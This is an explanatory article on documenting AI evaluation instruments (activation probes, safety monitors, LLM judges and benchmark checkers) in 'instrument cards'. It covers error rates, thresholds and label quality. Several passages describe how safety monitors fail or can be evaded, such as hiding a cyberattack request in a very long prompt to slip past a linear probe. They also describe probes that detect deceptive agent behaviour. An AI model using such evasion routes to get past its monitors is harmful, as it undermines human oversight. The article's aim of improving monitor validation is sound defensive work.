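# Model Cards and Instrument Cards for Interpretability and Evaluation Tools: Recording Data, Labels and Validation

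## Probes, monitors, judges and checkers, and what a model card is

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained machine-learning model and records what the model is for, how its developers tested it and how well it performed. An instrument card does the same for a tool whose output people use as evidence about an AI system. "Instrument card" is a descriptive name, not an established standard. Hardly anyone checks an AI system by hand, so when a developer reports that a language model rarely deceives its users, or that it solves 60% of a set of programming tasks, the result usually comes from such a tool, and errors in the tool carry over into the result. These tools are mostly probes, monitors, judges and checkers.

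### The four kinds of instrument

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the internal state of the language model processing it. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. These numbers, called activations, are intermediate results in the calculation of the model's next word. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what the layers of a network contribute. They found that the probes separated the categories better at deeper layers.

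A linear probe turns activations into a score by weighted addition. The simplest probe that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested has this form:

score = σ( (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ + b )

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, w is a list of weights of the same length, n is the number of tokens and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In a toy model with three activations per token, a text of two tokens might have activations (2, −1, 0.5) and (3, 1, 0). If the weights are (1, 0.5, −2), the first token gives 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the second gives 3 + 0.5 + 0 = 3.5. The average is 2. Adding b = −1 gives 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The developer sets w and b without changing the language model, by running labelled texts through it, storing the activations, and adjusting w and b until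 positive examples score near 1 and negative ones near 0.

For example, *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, replays records of agents at work through a model called GLM-4.7-Flash and applies linear probes to the activations at layer 27. From these activations, the probes produce a score for falsification, which an auditor can compare with what the agent visibly did.

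A monitor is any instrument that scores a system's inputs, outputs or activations during use and can trigger an action. A probe can be a monitor, since "monitor" refers to what a tool does and "probe" to how it is built. Kramár's group at Google DeepMind built probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash on a user's prompt and score the prompt as a possible request for help with a cyberattack. If the score passes a set value, software can start a countermeasure without human involvement instead of letting the model continue its answer. In one arrangement, the probe classifies only the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a second language model prompted to classify them. Kramár and colleagues found that this combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Their findings informed the probes that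 Google now runs in Gemini.

A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs. In October 2025, Anthropic launched Petri, an open-source toolbox in which one model, the auditor, plays out a scenario with the model under test, and another model, the judge, scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a collaboration with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute. It includes more than 170 ready-made scenario instructions and a fixed rubric, which the judge uses to score each transcript for deception, sycophancy and other behaviours. In a pilot on 14 models, Anthropic used the scores to pick the most worrying transcripts for people to read. The company has also used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

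A checker is a program, test suite or answer key that marks an output right or wrong. SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, sets tasks from real software projects. The model changes the code, and a set of tests marks the result pass or fail. Developers publish the total number of passes, and OpenAI also relies on capability measurements of this sort when it decides whether a model is safe to deploy. A checker involves no trained classifier, but it can still fail good code if the task is broken. The audit behind OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks were too strict, some too vague and some misleading.

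### Counting an instrument's errors

Suppose a deception probe scores 1,000 transcripts that people have read and labelled, 100 as deceptive and 900 as honest. We treat these labels as correct. The probe flags every transcript that scores above a chosen value, called the threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

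The true positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of deceptive transcripts that the probe flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of honest transcripts that the probe flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (80 of 125, or 64%). Unlike the two rates, precision falls when deceptive transcripts are rarer. All three figures are for a single threshold, and lowering it makes the probe flag more deceptive transcripts but also more honest ones.

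AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive transcripts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest ones 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The deceptive transcript scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. At a threshold of 0.65, the probe flags two deceptive transcripts and no honest ones. Adding 0.1 to every score leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but it moves the honest transcript at 0.6 to 0.7, above the threshold, and the false positive rate rises from zero to 25%.

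A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still detect poorly at the threshold someone actually uses. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* has an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, it detects 56.8% of the records that contain falsification. At a threshold that flags 1%, it detects 18.9%. An auditor who can tolerate only a 1% false alarm rate on neutral turns would miss about four in five of these records, which can't be inferred from the AUROC alone.

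### The model card of 2018

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers release every trained model with a one- or two-page record. They were thinking of the commercial face-analysis systems of the time, whose uneven errors were discovered only after companies had started using the systems. Their template has nine sections, and they filled it in for two models, the first of which was a network that detects smiles in photographs.

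| Section | What the developer records | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network |
| Intended use | Uses and users in view, and uses out of scope | Finding smiling photos, describing images to blind people; not for detecting emotion |
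| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may change performance | Gender and age group |
| Metrics | Measures, thresholds, treatment of uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same for the training set, or at least its make-up | Training portion of CelebA |
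| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by gender, by age and by both |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, mitigations | Faces of public figures only |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, gaps in testing | No labels for race or skin type; gender recorded as male or female only |

The seventh section contains the proposal's main demand. Mitchell and her colleagues wanted results for each relevant group and condition separately, and then for combinations of them, because an average can hide a failure completely. They took the point from a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people, but overlooked that the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were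 male factory workers. The smile detector had a milder fault of the same type. Its false discovery rate, the share of a detector's flags that are wrong (45 of 125 in the table of transcripts above), was much higher for older men than for any other group.

How well a probe works often depends on the form of the text. Kramár and colleagues broke down the errors of their plain linear probe by kind of prompt. It missed 13.69% of short prompts that asked for help with an attack, 63.32% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, and 99.13% of attacks buried in very long prompts, a kind absent from its training data. They also computed a single weighted error for the same probe, 6.18%, which gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. A card that reported only the weighted error would make the probe look like a usable monitor, even though a user could defeat it by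 pasting in a large amount of code.

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) compared public model cards with the template's nine sections and found that most development teams used the name "model card" without supplying the content. The cards gave especially little information on data collection and little explanation of the evaluation figures.

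The companion proposal for data, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), lists questions for dataset makers in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The paper adds that a datasheet does not demonstrate that the data capture the concept they are supposed to capture (construct validity), although it may contain enough information to show that they do not.

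### When the model is a measuring tool

Model cards have covered measuring tools from the start. The second example card of 2018 documented the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. The card defined a toxic comment as one that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive readers out of the conversation. The classifier's intended uses included helping human moderators and giving feedback to people writing comments; fully automatic moderation and verdicts on individuals were out of scope. The card also showed how much two versions of the same tool can differ. Mitchell and colleagues tested versions 1 and 5 on artificial sentences with different identity terms swapped in. Version 1 did badly on sentences with the words "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", and version 5 did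 much better.

Developers soon used the classifier for a purpose that is not among the card's examples. In an interview for Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw, who co-wrote the model-card paper, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to help evaluate the toxicity of their models' output. For *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues collected 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers tested the classifier itself in 83 of these papers and used it as a tool in 140, to study online discussion, filter training data or grade language models.

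This change of role is why an ordinary model card falls short. When a moderation tool flags a harmless comment, a moderator can see the mistake and let the comment through, but when the same tool is used to measure another system, the mistake becomes part of that system's reported result. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". A language model that wrote such sentences would have received a worse toxicity grade, and a reader of the published grade could not have told why. An instrument card has to give that reader enough information to judge how the tool's errors would shift the conclusion.

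An instrument is reliable if it gives the same answer when the thing measured has not changed, and valid if it measures what people claim it measures. Perspective was unreliable because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, took about 100,000 prompts that the service had scored by September 2020 and submitted the same texts again in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (They give the drop as 49%, though these two counts make it 46%.) They also rescored the stored outputs of 37 language models from HELM, a public benchmark, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd on the benchmark's main toxicity measure, although its outputs were unchanged. Researchers will soon be unable to repeat these tests,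 since the notice for Jigsaw's *Perspective API* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

The evidence for the classifier's validity depends on what it is claimed to measure. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test of it as a measure of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the true positive rate, was at most 0.33 against human coding at any threshold. Toxicity and incivility are different properties, so consistent scoring would not have made the classifier a good measure of incivility. Similarly, annotators labelled the smile detector's photographs by how the face looked, so even a detector that never erred on smiles would not measure happiness. The line about emotion on its card records this limit on validity.

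An instrument can also stay reliable but lose validity over time. The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro, return much the same verdict on the same code as they did in 2024. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, which means that its problems and solutions have entered the training data of new models. A model may now pass by recalling a solution instead of working it out.

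A further weakness of probes is that each one fits the activations of a single version, or checkpoint, of one model, whereas a toxicity classifier accepts text from any source. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, and then altered the models in ways that are routine in deployment. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.33% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning, a round of further training, did so in between 43% and 54% of cases.

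A model update can make a probe's threshold unsuitable even when the AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes would flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the host models with updated versions. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled or fell to half or less. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no probe's AUROC moved by more than 0.0058. As in the toy example with seven transcripts, the update shifted the scores without changing their order much. A developer who rechecked only the AUROC would miss the change in the false positive rate. The card for a probe therefore needs to record the exact checkpoint of the host model, the threshold in use, and the error rates measured for that pair.

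## What existing documentation templates ask for

No organisation appears to have published a template called an "instrument card"; a short search of the web and preprints found none. However, researchers have published templates for judges, explanation metrics, benchmark results and sets of test prompts, and medicine has had one for diagnostic tests since 2003. Six entries matter most to someone who relies on a probe or a monitor: the target property (what people claim the tool measures), the intended use, the data, the origin of the labels and their known errors, validation at a threshold, and expiry (the date or change after which the results no longer hold).

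### Judges and automatic graders

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) is the longest of these templates. It has 45 questions, divided among five cards, for people who use language models as judges ("LLJ" is short for "LLMs as judges").

| Card | Questions | What the user of the judge records |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 1–9 | Domain and its risks; the task and its limits; source and scope of the cases to grade; audience; the users' own background |
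| Evaluation criteria | 10–18 | The concept; desirable behaviour; the criteria, their validation, what they miss and whose values they embed |
| Prototyping | 19–27 | Test set and hard cases; models and prompts tried; tests of validity and reliability; stopping rule |
| Pipeline | 28–37 | Judge alone, jury of judges or judge with a human; model version, date and settings; prompts; cost; calculation of the final score |
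| Evaluation | 38–45 | Metrics and baselines for the judge; results by subgroup; limitations; maintenance or retirement; harms from wrong results |

The questions on criteria come from measurement theory in the social sciences. Users define the concept they want to measure before choosing criteria to stand in for it. For example, someone who wants to know whether summaries are good might have a judge grade them for coherence and informativeness. Those criteria leave out whether a summary helps its reader with their task, and users can record that omission under question 17.

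The questions about the judge's own accuracy are less specific. Users describe how they evaluated the judge and whether they tested it for validity and reliability, but no question mentions a threshold, a true positive rate or a false positive rate. "Correlation with human ratings of 0.8" would be an acceptable reply. Chehbouni and colleagues also let users decide what counts as good enough, and accept moderate agreement with people if it matches the state of the art. That is a poor guide for a safety monitor, because a judge that misses half of all deceptive transcripts is no safer if competing judges also miss half.

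*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, covers grading in more detail. Its 28 criteria fall under six headings: threat relevance; test construction, grading and scoring; model elicitation (how the testers drew out the model's abilities); model performance; baseline performance; and interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

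Seven of the criteria concern the answer key and the graders. Developers state who wrote the key or rubric and, for full credit, how they checked it and what they did with ambiguous questions. In a sample answer from McCaslin and colleagues, two experts with PhDs in microbiology write the rubric, two others check it, and the team drops five questions on which the checkers disagreed. If people grade the responses, developers report the graders' number, qualifications, recruitment and instructions, whether they graded blind, how they settled disagreements, and how closely they agreed. If a model grades, developers name the model and any modifications, include a sample prompt, and state whether they compared its grades with those of people or another automatic grader. Developers who made no comparison can still earn full credit by explaining why, because the standard scores only the reporting.

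A developer can report good agreement between a grader and experts even when the grader's errors change the conclusion. In one of the standard's sample answers, the developer states in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skills. In another, an automatic grader has a rank correlation of about 0.8 with three experts on 192 of 1,920 responses. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. If a grader put all responses in the same order as the experts but scored each one 5 percentage points higher, the correlation would be 1.0. Yet a model that the experts scored at 57% would get 62%, which would no longer count as strong evidence against expert-level skills.

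### Explanation metrics

Some instruments score explanations. A saliency map, for example, marks the pixels that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer, and researchers use metrics to rate how good such a map is. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed eleven surveys of this field, explainable AI or XAI. They found that researchers often introduce a metric without declaring which property it targets, and that few test its sensitivity or stability. Their card has 12 fields in four sections:

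- Identity: name of the metric, target property, and grounding level (proxy tasks, user studies, or domain experts in a real deployment).
- Scope and context: evaluation context (model architecture, type of data, scope of the explanation) and assumptions.
- Implementation and validation: available code, validation evidence, gaming risk, and known failure cases.
- Relationships and limitations: relationship to other metrics, handling of disagreements, and limitations, including contexts to avoid.

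The gaming-risk field records how a method could score well on the metric without improving the target property. On a monitor's card, it would record how a user could get an attack past the monitor. For the plain linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested, the card would list hiding the attack in a very long prompt.

Gipiškis and Kurasova filled in their card for Deletion AUC, a metric of faithfulness, which is whether the features that an explanation marks as important are the ones the model needs. The tester removes pixels step by step, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, records the model's confidence after each step, and calculates the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area indicates a more faithful explanation. If confidence starts at 0.9 and the tester removes a quarter of the pixels at a time, a faithful explanation might make it fall to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and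 0.1, for an area of 0.25. With a poor explanation, it might fall to 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, for an area of 0.60.

The filled-in card is useful but gets the direction of the score wrong, at least if the score is the area itself. The area is small when the model's confidence collapses and large when it holds up. Under gaming risk, the card describes a method that picks pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, so that confidence collapses for the wrong reason, and it calls the resulting score high. Under known failures, it describes a model that keeps its confidence by falling back on a redundant feature still in view, and it calls the resulting score artificially low. A field for the direction of the score might have exposed the mistake, but the template has none. A probe's card needs this field too, because a developer can train a deception probe to score honest text near 1 as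 easily as near 0.

### Benchmark results and test prompts

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short card for developers to publish with each model to report its benchmark results. The card lists the modalities and languages tested, the capability evaluations, the safety evaluations, and any footnotes. Each evaluation has a row with the ability or safety feature, the benchmark, the metric, the score without examples in the prompt, and the score under any other prompting strategy.

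The revised *EvalCards* (Dhar and colleagues, 2025) criticises the 2018 model card for lacking a dedicated structure for safety evaluations. Its own sample card, for the open model OLMo 2, has only one safety row, which gives a score of 80.6 on a combination of six datasets and lists the metric as "N.A". The row helps little, because a reader can't tell whether a judge or a checker produced the score, or how often it was wrong. Dhar and colleagues deliberately left out intended uses and training data to keep the card quick to write, but they want developers to update it with each major version of the model or significant fine-tuning.

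Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a website that assembles its records from existing sources, so developers don't have to fill in another form. Its reporting framework draws on a review of 52 papers and covers an evaluation's design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication. For each benchmark, the record includes the goal, audience, tasks, limitations, out-of-scope uses, the source and size of the data, and how the metrics are calculated and interpreted. An annotation field covers how annotators labelled the data, how much they agreed, and quality control. The record of each result has a required field, missing from the XAI card, for whether a lower score is better.

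The site also computes four signals: whether a report contains the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether results from different sources agree. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, it found differences above 5 points for 82 of 172 models that had scores from more than one source. For one model, QwQ-32B, three sources gave 76.40, 70.41 and 11.96. A benchmark's name doesn't identify the instrument well enough, so its card should also give the version, prompts and scoring rules.

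A voluntary field records whether a benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded, but nobody had filled it in for any of the 635 benchmarks. The EvalEval Coalition, which is behind the site, takes a missing field to mean that nobody has made a claim. Likewise, a blank under label errors on an instrument card should never be read as an error rate of zero.

GenderBench's *Probe Cards* describe "probes" in the sense of sets of test prompts for finding gender-related harms in language models, not activation probes. The schema has 19 fields, including the harms measured, the language and domain of the prompts, the source and number of items, the methodology and the limitations. One field records how the text indicates a person's gender, for instance by pronouns or names. The "use case" field describes what the model is doing in the prompt, not what the test results are good for. The field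 most worth borrowing is "realistic format", which addresses whether ordinary users might write such prompts, since developers of a deception probe trained on invented role-plays face much the same question.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on evaluating generative AI, has a card in its appendix that is closer in wording to an instrument card. The card's 12 headings include the aim and excluded uses, abstract concepts and their proxies, validity evidence, channels of bias, and possible misuse. None covers error rates or an end date.

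### What medicine asks of a diagnostic test

Like a blood test, a deployed monitor turns a measurement into a positive or negative result that someone acts on. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test's accuracy should report. It replaced a 2003 version. After the 2003 version was published, studies reported on average only 1.4 more items than before. In STARD, the target condition is the disease or condition that a test should detect, and the reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether a patient has it. A gold standard would be a reference standard free of error. Reference labels on prompts or transcripts are reference standards in this sense, but they are seldom free of error.

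The table applies some of the items to a monitor that flags requests for help with cyberattacks.

| STARD item | In a medical study | For the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 27 | Intended use and clinical role of the test | Whether a flag blocks the answer, calls in a second model or only creates a record |
| 10b, 11 | Reference standard and reasons for choosing it | Who or what decided that a prompt was a request for an attack, and why the developers trusted that verdict |
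| 12a | Cut-off for a positive result, and whether the researchers set it in advance | The threshold, and whether the developers chose it before they saw the test scores |
| 13b | Whether the assessors of the reference standard knew the test result | Whether the people labelling prompts could see the monitor's score |
| 15 | Handling of indeterminate results | What the developers did with prompts on which labellers couldn't decide |
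| 21a | Severity of disease among patients with the condition | Numbers of blatant, disguised and multi-turn attacks |
| 21b | Other diagnoses among patients without the condition | Numbers of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as legitimate security work |
| 23, 24 | Cross-tabulation; accuracy with its precision | The four counts of right and wrong results; error rates with confidence intervals |

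The items on the reference standard guard against inflated accuracy. If labellers can see that the monitor scored a doubtful prompt 0.95, some will label it an attack because of the score, and the monitor will appear more accurate than it is. If the developers drop every prompt on which labellers disagreed, they remove the hard cases, which also inflates the monitor's apparent accuracy.

Item 21b matters because false positive rates can differ between groups within a test set, which the overall rate doesn't show. Suppose a test set contains 900 harmless prompts, 850 from ordinary conversations and 50 from security professionals, and the monitor flags 5 of the ordinary ones and 25 of the professional ones. The overall false positive rate is 30 in 900, or 3.3%, but on a platform for security professionals it would be about 50%. Bossuyt and colleagues point out more generally that a test's sensitivity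 and specificity (the share of true negatives that test negative) vary with the setting and the patients.

In STARD, a test's intended use is its purpose, such as diagnosis, screening or monitoring. Its role is its position relative to other tests, such as triage before another test, a replacement for one or an addition to one. A probe that passes uncertain prompts to a second model, as Kramár and colleagues tried, does triage. The second model can correct false alarms among the prompts it receives, but it does not receive attacks that the probe confidently scored as harmless. If a probe blocks answers by itself, each false alarm turns away a legitimate user. The same error rates may be acceptable in one role and not in another, so readers can't judge the rates on a card that omits the role.

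### The templates side by side

The entries below list only what each template has a specific field for. An author could record more under a general heading such as "limitations".

| Template | Target property | Intended use | Data | Label origin and known errors | Validation at a threshold | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLJ Cards, Chehbouni and colleagues | Concept and criteria | Domain, context, audience | Cases, test set | No field | Validity and reliability; no threshold or error rates | Maintenance or retirement, for dynamic evaluations |
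| XAI Evaluation Card, Gipiškis and Kurasova | Property and its definition | Context; contexts to avoid | Type of data only | No field | Sensitivity, stability, correlation; no threshold | No field |
| EvalCards, Dhar and colleagues | Ability or safety feature | No field | Benchmark, languages, modalities | No field | No field | Update when the model changes |
| Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues | Goal of the benchmark | Audience, tasks, out-of-scope uses | Source, size, format | Annotation method, quality control, agreement | Quality checks; no error rates | Current status |
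| STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues | Capability and threat model | Scores that would rule a capability in or out | Number of items, sample item | Authors and checks of the answer key; graders and their agreement | Agreement of the automatic grader; no error rates | No field |
| Probe cards, GenderBench | Harms | No field | Source, size, domain, realism | How the text indicates gender | No field | No field |
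| STARD 2015, Bossuyt and colleagues | Target condition, by way of the reference standard | Intended use and clinical role | Choice and make-up of participants, place, dates | Reference standard, rationale, blinding | Cut-off, four counts, accuracy with intervals | No field |

Every template has somewhere to record the target property, but only STARD covers validation at a threshold. STREAM's thresholds apply to the final score of the model under test, so a reader still can't work out how often the automatic grader passes a wrong answer. None of the seven has a field for the estimated share of wrong labels. STREAM comes closest with its questions about checks on the answer key and agreement between graders, but graders who share a misunderstanding will agree on wrong labels.

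For activation probes, the largest gaps are the host model and the training data. LLJ Cards include the version of the judge, and STREAM includes the version of the model under test. But a probe fits only one checkpoint, so its card has to name the probe, the checkpoint and the layer together. Developers also train probes on labelled examples, whereas these templates mostly cover test data. STREAM does cover modifications to an automatic grader, which would include fine-tuning. The 2018 model card fills the training data gap with a section on that data.

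The most important entry on a deployed monitor's card is when its results expire. The status field in Evaluation Cards marks a benchmark as out of date only once somebody has noticed. Question 42 of the LLJ Cards is better because it requires users to plan how often to re-evaluate a judge in changing conditions, but it doesn't tie the check to a particular event. An update to the host model should trigger a re-evaluation, given the shifts in false positive rates that Shire and Kim found. If the card lists the error rates as valid only for the checkpoint tested, the operator knows to measure them again after any change.

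### Six entries for an instrument card

The minimal card below combines STARD's items on labels and thresholds with fields from the AI templates. If an author has no figure for an entry, writing "not measured" is more useful than leaving it blank.

1. Target property: what the instrument measures, in a definition precise enough for two readers to sort the same examples the same way, and whether a high score means more or less of it.
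2. Intended use: the decision that the score may inform, the instrument's role beside other checks, and the uses that the author rules out.
3. Data: the source, size and make-up of the training set and the test set, including the kinds of positives and negatives in each and how closely they resemble the material that the instrument will meet in use.
4. Label origin and known errors: who or what assigned the reference labels, whether they read each example, whether they could see the instrument's score, how often labellers disagreed, and the estimated share of wrong labels.
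5. Validation at a threshold: the threshold and when the developers chose it, the four counts, the error rates with confidence intervals for each important kind of example, and known ways to fool the instrument. For a probe, the entry also names the checkpoint and layer on which the developers measured all this.
6. Expiry: the date or the change, such as a new checkpoint or a new type of user, after which the results no longer count, and the person who has to repeat the validation.

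## Recording what the instrument measures and what it may be used for

A monitor's card needs to define the target property precisely enough to settle ambiguous cases. If the card says only "harmful cyber requests", two readers can sort the same prompts differently. For example, Kramár and colleagues include a question about how to execute a SQL injection attack (slipping database commands into a website's input fields) among their example attack prompts, but they count queries from learners on educational security platforms as harmless. A student on a security course might type the same question.

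### From a concept to a score

In *Measurement Validity* (2001), the political scientists Adcock and Collier divide measurement into four levels. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this scheme to generative AI. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a term. The systematized concept is the explicit definition a particular group adopts. The indicator, which Wallach's group calls the measurement instrument, is the procedure that produces scores. The score is the procedure's result for one case.

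| Level | "Harmful cyber request" |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Anything people might mean by the phrase: writing ransomware, scanning a stranger's network, testing an employer's server, asking how a past breach worked |
| Systematized concept | A request for help with an activity that is almost always malicious and has little legitimate defensive use |
| Indicator | A linear probe on the activations for the prompt, with a threshold of 0.7 |
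| Score | 0.73 for one prompt, which the probe therefore flags |

The definition in the table follows the one for prohibited use in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, but other definitions are possible. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic sorts cyber activity for its model Claude Fable 5 into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign groups, and blocks requests in the first two. "Dual-use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with an approach that focuses on whether the model's answer is safe, instead of classifying users' intentions as good or bad. Under this approach, the same question may be fine to answer in general terms but harmful to answer with a detailed recipe. A probe that reads only the prompt can't measure whether the answer is safe, because the answer doesn't exist yet.

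Kramár's group used both kinds of definition. For the short attack prompts, cybersecurity experts labelled the request. For attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as stories, an automatic grader checked that the model's answer was at least as harmful as the answer a Gemini variant without safety training gave to the undisguised request. A card for these probes should record both definitions, since a miss means something slightly different in each case.

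Writing down the systematized concept also separates complaints about the definition from complaints about the tool. Suppose a security professional objects that a monitoring probe flags authorised tests of a company's defences. The probe is wrong if the definition excludes such tests, but if it includes them, retraining the probe won't help and the developers have to reconsider the definition. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on model judges, describes measurement error as the difference between the observed score and the systematized concept, so without a definition there is nothing to measure the error against. A written definition is needed for deception too, which researchers also define in conflicting ways.

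Wallach and colleagues point out that two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only in general terms. Their developers did not make the definition more precise before collecting judgements from crowdworkers, so the workers had to rely on their own, possibly contradictory, ideas of whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

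*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) offers a sentence with four blanks that helps with drafting: the developer measures the amount of a concept in instances from a population. "Detects harmful cyber requests" fills in only the concept. A usable entry might be:

> This instrument measures whether a user's latest prompt, read with the earlier turns, asks for help with ransomware, mass data theft or another activity on the attached list. Requests disguised as fiction count, but explanations of past incidents and reviews of code for vulnerabilities do not. A general question about a technique such as SQL injection counts only if the user names a real target. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the prompt is more likely to be such a request. The population is English-language prompts from users without verified security credentials.

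Another developer might set the boundary for SQL injection elsewhere, but would at least know where this one is. The restriction to unverified users matters because Anthropic, for example, lets security professionals apply for verification, and its *Usage Policy* allows adjusted safeguards under that programme. A probe can't detect a user's verification status from the wording of a prompt.

### Identifying the instrument

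The name of a method doesn't identify an instrument. A reader needs enough detail to tell the tool apart from its close relatives:

- Probe: the host model and its exact checkpoint, the layer, the token positions that the probe reads, the rule for combining token scores, the threshold, and the file of trained weights.
- Judge: the model version and date of access, the full prompt, the sampling settings (such as temperature, which controls how random the output is), and the rule that turns the judge's reply into a score.
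- Checker: the version of the code and test files, and what the checker accepts, including its treatment of empty outputs, timeouts and correct answers in an unexpected format.

The rule for combining token scores can greatly change a probe's errors. Kramár's group trained linear probes to average the scores of all tokens, and also tried a different rule when using them. That rule keeps a running score, which for each token is half the token's own score plus half the previous running score. The prompt's final score is the highest running score. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, of which two neighbouring ones score 4 and the others 0. The average is 0.8, while the running score rises to 2 and then to 3, so the final score is 3. If the user adds 90 more tokens that score 0, the average falls to 0.08, but the highest running score is still 3.

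The card should state whether a linear probe uses averaging or a running score, because "a linear probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash" would describe both versions, and their error rates can differ widely. Kramár and colleagues tested both, setting a separate threshold for each. With averaging, the probe missed almost every attack in very long prompts. With the running score, it missed 1.73% of them, but it flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, up from 8.20%. The card should also point to the trained weights, because the same training procedure can produce noticeably different probes. Kramár and colleagues trained each type from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data.

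A judge's prompt can act like a threshold. When Kramár's group tried nine prompts for classifying requests with Gemini models, the prompts traded false alarms against misses, and none beat the original on both. The scoring rule also affects the result. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a method that converts a judge's probabilities for the replies "1" and "2" into a preference score. If the judge gives response 1 a probability of 0.6 in each of 100 comparisons, response 1 gets a preference score of 60%. Under a rule that takes the likelier reply each time, it would get 100 wins out of 100. Yet Chehbouni and colleagues note that some published studies name their judge only as "ChatGPT", without a version.

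### Naming the decision that follows

"For safety monitoring" is too vague as an intended use because it doesn't specify what happens after a flag. Mitchell and colleagues show why this matters with the example of surveillance, where operators may care most about misses and the people being watched may care most about false alarms.

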